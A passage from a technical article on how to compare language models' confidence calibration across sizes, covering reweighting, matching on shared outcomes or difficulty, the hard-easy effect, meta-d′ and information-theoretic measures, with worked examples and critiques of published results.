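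4. **Compare the mistakes between models.** For each confidence level, calculate the share of marked errors that are correct and the share of answers marked correct that are wrong. Small differences may be chance. If 20 of 100 randomly chosen marked errors turn out to be correct, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way.
5. **Correct the marks.** If the mistakes follow a pattern, as they did with Mistral's long answers, fix the grader, regrade everything and check a new sample. Otherwise, recalculate the scores from the hand-graded answers, weighting each by the number of answers it represents. If the sample includes 20 of a model's 80 confident marked errors, each counts four times.
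6. **Rank the models again.** Resample the hand-graded answers many times and recalculate the ranking each time. If the order of the sizes often changes, the sample is too small to support a trend, and the next step is to grade more answers.

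## Comparing models at equal accuracy

Two sizes of one model family rarely have the same accuracy on the same test, so a researcher who wants to compare their confidence at equal accuracy has to arrange the match. Yang and colleagues propose three procedures, which differ mainly in what they throw away. Suppose a small and a large model answer the same 1,000 questions:

| | Large model right | Large model wrong |
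|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 450 | 50 |
| Small model wrong | 250 | 250 |

The large model's accuracy is 70% and the small model's is 50%.

One procedure keeps only the questions with a shared outcome, where both models were right or both were wrong. On those questions both models have an accuracy of

both right / (both right + both wrong) = 450 / 700 = 64.3%

and the researcher calculates ECE or the Brier score from them alone. This discards 300 questions, 250 of which only the large model could answer. In Yang and colleagues' own data, the share of questions kept ranged from 55% to 93%, with a median of 78%.

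Reweighting keeps every answer but changes how much each one counts. If the more accurate model has accuracy a and the other has accuracy t, the more accurate model's answers get these weights:

correct answer: t / a

incorrect answer: (1 − t) / (1 − a)

In the example, each of the large model's correct answers counts as 0.714 of an answer and each incorrect one as 1.667. Correct answers then carry half of the total weight, as they do for the small model, whose answers keep a weight of 1. ECE and the Brier score use these weights in place of counts. This method keeps every answer, but the large model's actual error rate no longer affects its score. The score is also less precise, because a few heavily weighted errors can dominate it. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is a standard measure of this loss, and in the example the 1,000 weighted answers are about as precise as 840 unweighted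 ones. In Yang and colleagues' data, the median effective sample size was 90% of the full sample and the lowest was 14%.

Reweighting does not change AUROC, because all correct answers get one weight and all incorrect answers get another. It therefore does not reduce the problems AUROC has when models make different errors.

In the last procedure, both models rate the same pool of answers. The pool for question i, U_i, contains each model's answer, and an answer that both models gave appears once. With e(s) as a model's confidence in answer s, and y(s) as 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if not,

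Brier score on the pool = average of (e(s) − y(s))² over all answers in all pools

Suppose the two models gave the same wrong answer to 100 of the 250 questions that both missed. The pool then has 750 correct answers and 700 incorrect ones, so its accuracy is 51.7% for both models. Questions on which the models disagreed count twice.

This resembles the experiment in which Kadavath and colleagues had models judge answers by models of other sizes. It departs from the usual setup, in which a model rates only its own answers. The larger model also keeps an advantage, because a model that can answer a question correctly can easily recognise a wrong answer to it.

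### How often the ranking reverses

Yang and colleagues applied the procedures to the eight pairs whose accuracy and ECE gaps they had correlated. The three size pairs are Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and 120B. The five pairs that differ only in reasoning are Qwen3 8B, 14B and 32B, each with reasoning on versus off, and the two GPT-OSS models, each at high versus low reasoning effort.

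Every model answered five sets of questions. FreshQA (600 questions) and TriviaQA (1,500) test factual knowledge. GPQA Diamond (198) has graduate-level science questions, LiveBench (200) has reasoning problems, and the selection from MMLU-Pro (2,841) covers computer science, chemistry and physics. The confidence measures were stated percentages, P(True) and agreement among ten sampled answers (self-consistency).

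Two scores and three procedures bring the total to 720 comparisons. Yang and colleagues count a ranking reversal when the model with the better raw score has the worse score after matching. They found 265 reversals, or 37% of the comparisons. For size pairs, the rate ranged from 0% to 53% depending on the score, the procedure and the source of confidence.

Some of these reversals could be due to chance, especially on the two tests with about 200 questions. Yang and colleagues therefore resampled the questions 2,000 times and repeated every comparison. Only 122 of the 265 reversals, or 17% of all comparisons, persisted in at least 95% of the resamples. Reversals were much less common when the two models' accuracies were within ten points of each other. Beyond ten points, the rate didn't keep rising with the accuracy gap.

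A reversal can favour either model, so the rate doesn't show how often the larger one loses its lead. The published ECEs for stated confidence do show this for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1:

| Test | Models | Accuracy | ECE, smaller | ECE, larger | ECE, larger, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | Qwen2.5 | 21.4%, 38.7% | 0.533 | 0.423 | 0.584 |
| FreshQA | Llama 3.1 | 32.1%, 49.3% | 0.507 | 0.329 | 0.519 |
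| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 | 41.4%, 71.7% | 0.328 | 0.206 | 0.400 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 | 59.9%, 79.1% | 0.299 | 0.189 | 0.295 |
| GPQA | Qwen2.5 | 33.3%, 50.0% | 0.548 | 0.412 | 0.571 |
| GPQA | Llama 3.1 | 18.7%, 39.9% | 0.637 | 0.455 | 0.504 |
| LiveBench | Qwen2.5 | 17.0%, 36.5% | 0.741 | 0.579 | 0.768 |
| LiveBench | Llama 3.1 | 9.5%, 22.5% | 0.730 | 0.538 | 0.603 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5 | 49.0%, 71.6% | 0.448 | 0.230 | 0.436 |
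| MMLU-Pro | Llama 3.1 | 31.6%, 57.6% | 0.573 | 0.285 | 0.402 |

The larger model has the lower raw ECE in all ten rows, but in only five after reweighting. The 72B Qwen model keeps its lead only on MMLU-Pro, while the 70B Llama model keeps its lead on every test except FreshQA.

The published tables contain some mistakes. On FreshQA, they list a reweighted ECE of 0.568 for the 7B Qwen model. Its ECE should still be 0.533, because the less accurate model's answers keep their original weights. The 72B model's ECE is higher than either figure.

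The mistake in the GPT-OSS size comparison is more serious, because the reweighted figures do not compare the two sizes at equal accuracy. They were copied from the comparison of reasoning levels, which reweighted each model to its own accuracy at low effort, 52.0% for the 20B model and 74.9% for the 120B model. On TriviaQA, the 120B model has the lower ECE for stated confidence both before reweighting (0.118 against 0.250) and after it (0.170 against 0.311), but these figures don't show whether it would keep that lead at equal accuracy.

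A rough check using the raw Brier scores shows that the 120B model keeps its lead over the 20B model at equal accuracy, though possibly by very little. The 120B model scores 0.129 with 21.2% of its answers wrong, and the 20B model scores 0.243 with 39.7% wrong. Even if the whole 0.129 came from wrong answers, raising their share to 39.7% would multiply the 120B model's score by 1.87, to 0.242. The published figures aren't enough to determine what happens to ECE. The same copying affects all the GPT-OSS size rows. If Yang and colleagues calculated their reversal rates from these rows, a third of the size comparisons behind the 53% figure weren't properly matched.

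The results change when the models rate a shared pool of answers. With stated confidence, the larger Qwen and Llama models have lower ECE and lower Brier scores on all five tests. With self-consistency, the smaller models have lower Brier scores in eight of the ten comparisons and tie in the other two. Which size is better therefore still depends on how the researcher obtains confidence, even when the answers are fixed.

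The reversals also occur on tasks with partial credit. Yang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 7B and 72B on following several instructions at once and on writing programs that must pass a series of tests. The 72B model had the lower raw ECE on both tasks, by 0.058 and 0.080 respectively. After reweighting, the 7B model had the lower ECE on both, by 0.031 and 0.085.

### A calibrated model that loses

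An easy way to test a matching procedure is to apply it to a model with nothing wrong with it. Take one of the calibrated models from the discussion of AUROC, which gives half of its 1,000 answers a confidence of 0.9 and the other half 0.5, and is right 70% of the time. Now reweight it to an accuracy of 50%:

| Confidence | Right and wrong answers | Right and wrong, reweighted | Accuracy, reweighted |
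|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 450 and 50 | 321 and 83 | 79.4% |
| 0.5 | 250 and 250 | 179 and 417 | 30.0% |

ECE = 0.405 × 0.106 + 0.595 × 0.200 = 0.162

If the other model is 50% accurate and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, its ECE is 0.10. Reweighting therefore ranks a model that is overconfident on average above one that is perfectly calibrated. The calibrated model's confidence of 0.9 matched its actual accuracy, but reweighting scores it as though it had got many more questions wrong while leaving its confidence unchanged.

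How much a calibrated model loses this way follows from the propositions on accuracy and ECE. With μ1 and μ0 again as mean confidence on correct and incorrect answers, its ECE after reweighting from accuracy a down to t is

(a − t)(1 − μ1 + μ0)

Here the means are 0.757 and 0.567, so the penalty is 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.162. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE rises by the same amount. On FreshQA, reweighting added 0.161 to the 72B Qwen model's ECE, more than its raw lead of 0.110.

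The Brier score is harder to fool in this example. The calibrated model scores 0.220 after reweighting and its rival scores 0.26. But it can still go wrong when confidence doesn't vary. Suppose one model gives every answer 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, and the other gives every answer 0.6 and is right 50% of the time. The table compares them at each of those accuracies:

| Accuracy for both | Brier score, always 0.7 | Brier score, always 0.6 | ECE, always 0.7 | ECE, always 0.6 |
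|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Which model does better depends on whether the researcher matches accuracy at the weaker model's level or the stronger model's. Yang and colleagues always use the weaker model's level.

Weather and economic forecasters have a similar problem. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared two forecasters. The first makes the best possible use of the available information, and the second adds 2.5 standard deviations to each of the first's forecasts. Their mean squared errors are 0.67 and 6.96 over all outcomes, but 2.12 and 1.61 over the highest 5%, where the second forecaster scores better. Selecting cases by their outcome rewards forecasts that lean towards the selected outcome. Reweighting towards errors has a weaker form of the same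 effect, and it rewards low confidence. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping cases by the forecast instead and averaging the outcomes in each group, which is how ordinary ECE works.

Reweighting assumes that confidence on correct answers and confidence on incorrect answers each remain comparable when accuracy changes. Yang and colleagues state this assumption, which is close to the one behind their propositions. Calibrated models generally violate this assumption, for the reason given earlier.

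They justify the weights by comparing them to those used in medical studies, where researchers reweight patients so that treated and untreated groups match on traits such as age. The analogy is weak in one respect, because a treatment can't change a patient's age, but replacing a small model with a large one does change which answers are correct. Correctness is therefore affected by model size, the variable under study, and adjusting for it can create a difference that wasn't there.

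One possible repair is to adjust confidence along with accuracy. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows that even the best possible classifier needs such a correction when the proportions of the outcomes change. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives a correction for medical predictions which, applied here, becomes

logit(new confidence) = logit(c) + logit(t) − logit(a)

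This changes the calibrated model's confidences from 0.9 and 0.5 to 0.794 and 0.30. These equal the reweighted accuracies in the table, so the model's ECE returns to zero.

The correction can change the ECE of a miscalibrated model. A model that always gives a confidence of 0.9 and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of 0.10. Matching it to 50% accuracy lowers its confidence to 0.69 but raises its ECE to 0.19. The error in log-odds stays the same, but it makes a bigger difference to probabilities near 50%.

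### What reweighting can still show

If a larger model's lead disappears after reweighting, its better raw score could have come from its accuracy alone, so that score isn't evidence of better self-knowledge. This doesn't show that the larger model is worse calibrated. The lead disappears in four of the five Qwen comparisons in the table.

Matching the more accurate model down to the other's accuracy puts it at a disadvantage unless it is underconfident. The 70B Llama model still leads the 8B model on four tests after matching, which is good evidence that its stated confidence is better.

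The reweighted scores also reveal where such a lead comes from. A model's Brier score changes in a straight line with the share of correct answers, so the raw and reweighted values together give its average squared error on each kind of answer:

| Model on MMLU-Pro | Squared error when right | Squared error when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.10 | 0.53 |

The Qwen model states very high confidence whether it is right or wrong. The Llama model is noticeably less confident when it is wrong, but also somewhat less confident when it is right. If a study published every model's error on right answers and its error on wrong answers, readers could calculate the Brier score at any accuracy. A model with the lower error on both would have the better Brier score whichever accuracy the researcher chose.

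### Keeping only shared outcomes

Yang and colleagues recommend reweighting as the default and shared outcomes as a check on it, because the two procedures agreed in 79.2% of cases on whether the ranking reversed. However, both procedures change the proportions of right and wrong answers after the fact, so they can agree by making the same mistake.

Suppose two models are perfectly calibrated, and each gives every answer a confidence equal to its own accuracy. The larger model answers everything that the smaller one does, plus some more. Both have an ECE of zero on the full test, but not on the questions with shared outcomes:

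| Accuracy, smaller and larger | Accuracy on shared outcomes | ECE, smaller | ECE, larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 70% | 62.5% | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| 40%, 60% | 50.0% | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 20%, 40% | 25.0% | 0.050 | 0.150 |

The larger model scores better on the easy test and the smaller one on the hard test, though neither has any calibration error. Under these assumptions, the ranking reverses where the two models' accuracies average 50%.

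*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* reports Brier scores that got worse with model size, although every model had the same accuracy, 54.3%. Accuracy was equal because Hager, Zeng and Andrews kept 1,436 science and technology questions from MMLU-Pro that Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Microsoft's Phi-4 (14B) had either all got right (780) or all got wrong (656).

On the full set of questions, the trend ran the other way:

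| Model | Accuracy, all questions | Brier score, all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 0.423 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% | 0.387 |
| Phi-4 14B | 68.0% | 0.265 |

Keeping only the questions that all three models got right or all three got wrong lowered the share of wrong answers from 63% to 46% for the 8B model and raised it from 32% to 46% for the 14B model. Since all three were overconfident, this change alone would make the smallest model look better calibrated and the largest look worse.

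The method of estimating confidence may also have favoured the smallest model. Confidence came from a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether its answer is correct. Hager and colleagues trained these probes on questions so easy that every model got over 90% right, to study what happens when hard training questions run out. A probe needs examples of wrong answers to learn to recognise them. On a similarly easy test, ARC-Easy, the 8B model got 7.1% of questions wrong, the 12B model 2.9% and the 14B model 2.1%, so the larger models' probes probably had fewer errors to learn from.

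When the researchers trained the probes on versions of the models they had deliberately made less reliable, the Brier score no longer followed a consistent trend with size. The three models also come from three developers. Another limitation, which Hager and colleagues acknowledge, is that the questions on which all three models agree are likely to be the very easy and very hard ones, where a confidence score is least useful.

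### Matching on difficulty

A model can't predict which of its answers will be wrong, but its confidence may reflect how hard a question is. A fairer way to equalise accuracy is therefore to choose questions by a measure of difficulty fixed before either model answers them. The calibrated model in the earlier example assigns a confidence of 0.9 to questions that are easy for it and 0.5 to questions that are hard for it. If the researcher tests it only on the hard ones, its accuracy falls to 50%, its confidence is 0.5 throughout and its ECE is still zero. The comparison now correctly ranks it above the rival, which has an ECE of 0.10.

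Difficulty can come from the answers of other models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) and *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) both use the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, chosen together to fit all the recorded answers as well as possible:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

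A model with an ability of 2 has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 2, while a model with an ability of 1 has a 27% chance. The weaker model reaches 50% on questions of difficulty 1. The panel that supplies the answers must exclude the models being compared, or their errors would again affect which questions are included.

With difficulties in hand, the researcher sorts the questions into bands and looks for bands where the two models have the same accuracy. In this invented example, confidence depends on accuracy in the same way for both sizes:

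| Questions | Small model: accuracy | Small model: confidence | Large model: accuracy | Large model: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 85% | 90% | 90% |
| Medium | 60% | 75% | 80% | 85% |
| Hard | 40% | 65% | 60% | 75% |

Over the whole test, the small model is overconfident by 15 points and the large one by about 7. But in bands of questions where each model is 80% accurate, both are overconfident by 5 points, and in bands where each is 60% accurate, both are overconfident by 15. The large model looks better calibrated only because the same questions are easier for it. To avoid choosing bands that match only by luck, the researcher should pick them using one half of the questions and calculate the scores on the other half.

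With this method, the two models answer different questions, and the hard questions may differ from the easy ones in topic or length. The Rasch model also assumes that all language models find the same questions hard, which is less plausible when their training data differ. Another option is to stop training the larger model when it reaches the smaller model's accuracy, so that both can answer the same questions.

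### The hard-easy effect

In the invented example, confidence changes by half as much as accuracy. People's confidence also changes less than their accuracy. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports this hard-easy effect in eleven language models.

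Part of the effect can be an artefact of how researchers define difficulty. If they call questions hard because a model got them wrong, some will be questions on which the model was merely unlucky, and its confidence there will look too high. Michael and colleagues avoided this with LifeEval, a test whose difficulty comes from official US life tables. The model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at which they will die, and gives its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The tables supply the true probability for any guess, so no one has to grade the answers. The difficulty of a question is 1 minus the highest probability that any guess could achieve, which also comes from the tables.

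| Allowed error | Average confidence | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The models were overconfident by about 25 points on the hardest questions and underconfident by about 12 on the easiest. Their confidence rose by 46 points from the hardest questions to the easiest, while the actual probability rose by 82.

For each model, Michael and colleagues fitted a straight line to overconfidence against difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as much as difficulty rises, and a slope near 1 means that confidence hardly changes. The slope averaged 0.17 for the five models marketed as reasoning models and 0.73 for the other six. Llama 3.1 is the only generation with two models that clearly differ in parameter count. Its slope was 0.94 at 8B and 0.87 at 70B, so confidence was only slightly more responsive to difficulty in the model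 with nearly nine times as many parameters.

LifeEval also equalises accuracy without selection. Because nobody can predict a death precisely, the best possible average score is 56.8%, and all eleven models scored between 48.4% and 54.5%. Their ECEs still ranged from 0.025 to 0.267, so differences in accuracy can't be the main cause of that variation.

In the Llama pair, the larger model was worse calibrated. The 8B model had an accuracy of 48.4% and an ECE of 0.142, while the 70B model had an accuracy of 53.5% and an ECE of 0.185. The 70B model's average confidence was 12 points higher, but its accuracy was only 5 points higher. Some models had apparently memorised the life tables, but few of the Llama models' responses showed strong signs of memorisation (9.9% at 8B and 7.5% at 70B). The hard-easy effect also remained when Michael and colleagues excluded every response with even weak signs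 of it.

The same two models took another test at equal accuracy, based on HaluEval, a collection of true and deliberately false answers. All eleven models rated the same 1,790 answers, of which 52.1% were correct. The prompt told each model that the answers were its own, though another system had written them. The larger Llama model did better, with an ECE of 0.14 against 0.20. So the 70B model was better at judging answers it was given and worse at judging its own forecasts, and each test alone would have suggested a general effect of size, but in opposite directions.

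## Scoring confidence against what accuracy allows

Matching procedures change which answers count, or how much each one counts. A researcher can instead keep every answer and compare the model's score with the best score its accuracy allows. Normalised AURC is a simple version of this comparison that places a model between random and perfect ranking. Psychologists use a more exact version for two-choice tasks, where signal-detection theory predicts how well an ideal judge could do.

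### Meta-d′ step by step

Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau published the method in 2012. Suppose a model is given 2,000 sentences, half of them missing the word "the". It labels each sentence complete or incomplete and rates its confidence in each label.

1. **Measure d′ from the answers.** The hit rate is the share of incomplete sentences that the model calls incomplete, here 84.1%. The false-alarm rate is the share of complete sentences that it calls incomplete, here 15.9%. Then d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z gives the point on the standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left. Here d′ = 1 − (−1) = 2.
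2. **Find the d′ that would explain the confidence ratings.** Suppose the AUROC of the ratings is 0.66. An ideal judge with d′ = 2 would have reached 0.80, and one with d′ = 1 would have reached 0.66. The model's confidence is therefore as good as that of an ideal judge with half its evidence, so meta-d′ is 1.
3. **Divide.** The M-ratio is meta-d′ / d′ = 0.5.

Software fits meta-d′ to the numbers of right and wrong answers at each confidence level, accounting for any bias towards one of the two answers. An M-ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings reflect all the evidence behind the answers. The ratio can exceed 1 if the judge receives more evidence between answering and rating.

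### Three models on two-choice tasks

Servajean and Servajean had their three models rate their confidence from 1 to 5 on every trial. Besides looking for a missing "the", the models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative and whether it came from speech or writing.

| Task | Model | d′ | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.874 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.805 |
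| | Mistral | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.852 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.726 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.629 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.668 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.772 |
| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.565 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.546 |

All nine M-ratios are reliably below 1, so every model left some evidence unused. DeepSeek's AUROC falls from 0.805 on the first task to 0.565 on the last, but its M-ratio hardly changes. The AUROC fell because the last task provided much weaker evidence about which answers were right, not because DeepSeek's ability to recognise errors collapsed.

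Across the nine rows, the rank correlation with d′ is 0.9 for AUROC and 0.45 for the M-ratio. The two scores can rank models in opposite orders. DeepSeek on the first task has a higher AUROC than Mistral on the second (0.805 against 0.668) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77). Servajean and Servajean chose this comparison to illustrate the problem, and it changes both the model and the task. When the models did the same task, AUROC and the M-ratio mostly led to the same conclusions, partly because the models' d′ values were close on two of the three tasks.

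The experiment shows what a study of model size could measure if it used two-choice tasks and enough trials. It doesn't test size, because each model comes from a different developer.

### Questions without two possible answers

Most language model benchmarks aren't two-choice tasks. If a model names James Monroe as the third US president, the answer is wrong, but there is no hit rate or false-alarm rate from which to calculate d′.

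Some researchers treat "correct" and "incorrect" as the two categories instead. Cacioli did so in an early version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* but later abandoned the approach. Both d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of confidence against correctness, which forces their ratio close to 1. The remaining differences between models followed how widely confidence varied on wrong answers relative to right ones, with a rank correlation of 0.95, and had little to do with how efficiently the models used their evidence.

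Dai and Wang (2026) make a similar substitution in *Beyond 0–100*, using three benchmarks of multiple-choice questions and maths problems. In both of their size comparisons within a model family, the larger model has the higher M-ratio. The last column below estimates the d′ they used by dividing meta-d′ by the M-ratio. The estimate is rough because the published figures are averages over the benchmarks.

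| Model | Total parameters | Accuracy | AUROC | Meta-d′ | M-ratio | Implied d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 109B | 72% | 0.80 | 1.52 | 0.76 | 2.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400B | 76% | 0.84 | 1.65 | 0.82 | 2.01 |
| Qwen3 | 30B | 68% | 0.74 | 1.22 | 0.62 | 1.97 |
| Qwen3 | 235B | 79% | 0.82 | 1.51 | 0.78 | 1.94 |

The larger Qwen model is 11 points more accurate, but its implied d′ is slightly lower. Dai and Wang calculate d′ from how often confidence exceeds a threshold on correct and incorrect answers, so it doesn't measure how well the model answers. Dividing by d′, which is about 2 for every model, can't correct for accuracy. These M-ratios rank the study's six main models in the same order as AUROC and are no better evidence about size.

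When Dai and Wang asked for confidence on a scale of 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100, Maverick's M-ratio rose from 0.82 to 0.89. That change is bigger than the difference between Maverick and Scout, so any comparison of stated confidence across model sizes should use the same scale for every model.

### How much confidence reveals about correctness

Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, proposed a measure that needs only a confidence score and a grade for each answer. It starts from entropy, the uncertainty about whether a randomly chosen answer is correct. At accuracy a, this is

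H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

The entropy of correctness, H(a), is 1 bit at 50% accuracy and 0.47 bits at 90%, where a guess of "correct" is usually right. Knowing the model's confidence can reduce this uncertainty. The uncertainty that remains is the entropy at each confidence level, averaged over all answers. The reduction is the information that confidence provides about correctness, and dividing it by H(a) gives the share of the original uncertainty that confidence removes. Cacioli used this normalised measure to compare the four models in the grading example.

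The small calibrated model from the discussion of AUROC gives half its answers 0.9 confidence and half 0.5, and is right 70% of the time. Its information is

0.881 − (0.5 × 0.469 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.147 bits

and 0.147 / 0.881 = 0.17. The two large models from the same example score very differently:

| Model | Accuracy | Entropy (bits) | Information (bits) | Normalised information | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
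| Small | 70.0% | 0.881 | 0.147 | 0.17 | 0.738 |
| Large A | 90.0% | 0.469 | 0.021 | 0.04 | 0.639 |
| Large B | 89.2% | 0.494 | 0.229 | 0.46 | 0.907 |

Normalised information has the same problem as AUROC when models make different errors, and both measures rank these three calibrated models in the same order. They also ranked Cacioli's four models in the same order.

The information depends only on how accurate the answers are at each confidence level, not on how the levels are labeled. A model that gave its wrong answers high confidence and its right answers low confidence could still get a perfect score. AUROC would reveal this reversal because it would fall below 0.5.

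### Ideal judges still get different scores

Dividing by entropy doesn't give equally good judges equal scores. The table shows ideal judges, all with an M-ratio of 1, on two-choice tasks where every question is equally hard.

| d′ | Accuracy | Normalised information | Relative metainformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.32 | 0.52 |

If d′ rose from 1 to 3 between the smallest model and the largest, normalised information would increase more than fivefold, even if every model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones as well as its evidence allowed. The score also rises when only the proportions of right and wrong answers change. If right and wrong answers each keep their confidence distribution from the ten-answer example, AUROC stays at 0.78, but normalised information rises from 0.24 at 30% accuracy to 0.32 at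 80%.

The last column is a correction from Meyen, Göppert and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*. They point out that dividing by entropy sets an impossible standard for two-choice tasks. A model that always picks the likelier option is never less than 50% sure of it, so some uncertainty must remain whenever it makes errors. The most informative judge at a given accuracy is one that either knows the answer for certain or guesses. Its confidence carries H(a) − 2(1 − a) bits when the two options are equally common, and relative metainformation divides by this maximum:

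relative metainformation = information / (H(a) − 2(1 − a))

A judge that knows half the answers and guesses the rest has a normalised information of 0.38, but its relative metainformation is 1. This new score can range from 0 to 1 at any accuracy. It still rises from 0.19 to 0.52 for the ideal judges in the table, and Meyen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully separate confidence from accuracy.

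Their objection to entropy is weaker for open questions. A model's best guess at an obscure date may have only a 5% chance of being right, so confidence can in principle identify nearly every error. The full entropy is then a reasonable maximum.

Dayan also offers a version that divides the measure by the information an ideal judge with the same d′ would have. Every ideal judge in the table then scores 1, but this version needs d′, so it works only for two-choice tasks.

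### Small samples favour accurate models

Information has a further problem that AUROC doesn't. In a finite sample, some confidence levels will have more errors than others by luck, so even random confidence appears to carry some information. A standard approximation for this bias, with k confidence bins and N answers, is

(k − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

With eight bins and 200 answers, this bias is about 0.025 bits. Dividing by the entropy of correctness leaves it at 0.025 when accuracy is 50% but raises it to about 0.09 when accuracy is 95%. If the largest model in a series were the most accurate, its confidence could appear more informative purely because of this bias.

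Cacioli estimated the bias by shuffling confidence scores among the answers 2,000 times and recalculating the information each time. Subtracting the average shuffled result from the original removes most of the bias. Researchers should also use the same number of bins for every model. Dayan shows that splitting confidence into more levels tends to raise the measured information, because finer levels can reveal real differences in accuracy.

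### How well the corrections work on people

The corrections also need testing on data where the judges aren't ideal. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures of how well people's confidence tracks their accuracy. Rahnev checked how much each measure depended on task performance, using three datasets in which a total of 970 people made two-choice judgments about images at several levels of difficulty. A good measure should give the same person about the same score on easy and hard images.

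Cohen's d measures, in standard deviations, how much the score changes from the hardest images to the easiest. A positive value means the score rises as the task gets easier.

| Measure | Cohen's d |
|---|---|
| Meta-d′ | 2.47 |
| AUROC | 2.29 |
| M-ratio | −0.18 |
| AUROC divided by an ideal judge's AUROC | −0.39 |
| AUROC minus an ideal judge's AUROC | −0.49 |
| Meta-d′ minus d′ | −0.58 |

The M-ratio removes most of the dependence on accuracy but overcorrects slightly, and subtracting d′ from meta-d′ overcorrects more. Guggenmos (2021) explains why in *Measuring metacognitive performance*. Someone who picks confidence ratings at random has a meta-d′ of about 0 on any task, so meta-d′ minus d′ is about −d′. This difference falls as the person answers more questions correctly, even though their confidence ratings remain uninformative. Their M-ratio correctly stays close to 0.

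Guggenmos found the same overcorrection in a public database of confidence experiments with 6,912 participants. For each extra unit of d′, the M-ratio fell by 0.08 on average and the difference by 0.17. If language models had the same slope, which nobody has shown, GPT-5's much higher d′ on the missing-word task would have lowered its M-ratio by about 0.13 relative to the other two models. That is as large as its measured lead, so the true lead could be about twice the reported one.

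The bias is also nonlinear. Guggenmos simulated people whose confidence ratings contained a fixed amount of random noise. Their M-ratio rose steeply as accuracy moved away from chance, then declined slowly once d′ passed about 2. A series of increasingly large models, starting with one near chance, could show the same rise and fall even if the noise in their confidence stayed constant.

Estimates are also least reliable near chance, where the M-ratio divides by a d′ close to zero. In the simulations, M-ratios from repeated tests of 400–600 trials correlated at about 0.4 when accuracy was 60% and about 0.8 when it was 80%. Guggenmos recommends at least 400 trials and about 80% accuracy. Very accurate models need far more trials, and Servajean and Servajean doubled theirs to 20,000 for the task where d′ exceeded 3.

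Rahnev recommends using a single level of difficulty, because mixing easy and hard items inflates the M-ratio. For example, the judge that knows half the answers and guesses the rest has an accuracy that implies a d′ of only 1.35, but its AUROC is higher than that of an ideal judge with d′ = 2 on equally hard questions. Its M-ratio is therefore well above 1, although it has no extra evidence. Rahnev warns against reading an M-ratio above or below 1 as proof that a judge gained or lost evidence. In a size study, a mix that is varied for a small model may be uniformly easy for a large one.

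### Choosing a correction

For a two-choice task, the M-ratio is the best-tested option. It works best when every model has a d′ above 1, which means an accuracy of at least 69% for a model with no bias towards either answer. The questions should be similarly difficult. If d′ still varies between model sizes, Guggenmos suggests including it in a regression, with d′ calculated from one half of the trials and the M-ratio from the other. If both came from the same trials, a lucky run of correct answers would raise d′ and lower the M-ratio, creating a false link between them.

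For open questions and multiple choice with more than two options, normalised information is usable but less well tested, and Rahnev's comparison didn't include it. A score that rises with model size isn't enough to show better confidence estimation, since ideal judges also score higher as their evidence improves. The result is more convincing if the larger model also does better on questions matched for difficulty, or if the two models have similar accuracy. For four-option questions, *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* (Fitousi, 2025) offers a generalised measure that also uses which option was right and which one the judge chose. It therefore measures the quality of both the answers and the confidence, which a study of model size would need to separate.

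A study should report the raw score alongside the corrected one whenever someone might use the confidence to decide which answers to trust. On the missing-word task, Mistral's M-ratio of 0.69 seems respectable, but its AUROC was only 0.546. The gap is due partly to weak evidence and partly to coarse ratings, since Mistral gave nearly all its answers one of two confidence levels. An ideal judge with Mistral's meta-d′ of 0.86 and finely graded confidence would have an AUROC of about 0.64. The M-ratio adjusts for both limitations, but a user trying to find Mistral's errors has only the ratings it actually gives.

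## Separating parameter count from training tokens and data mix

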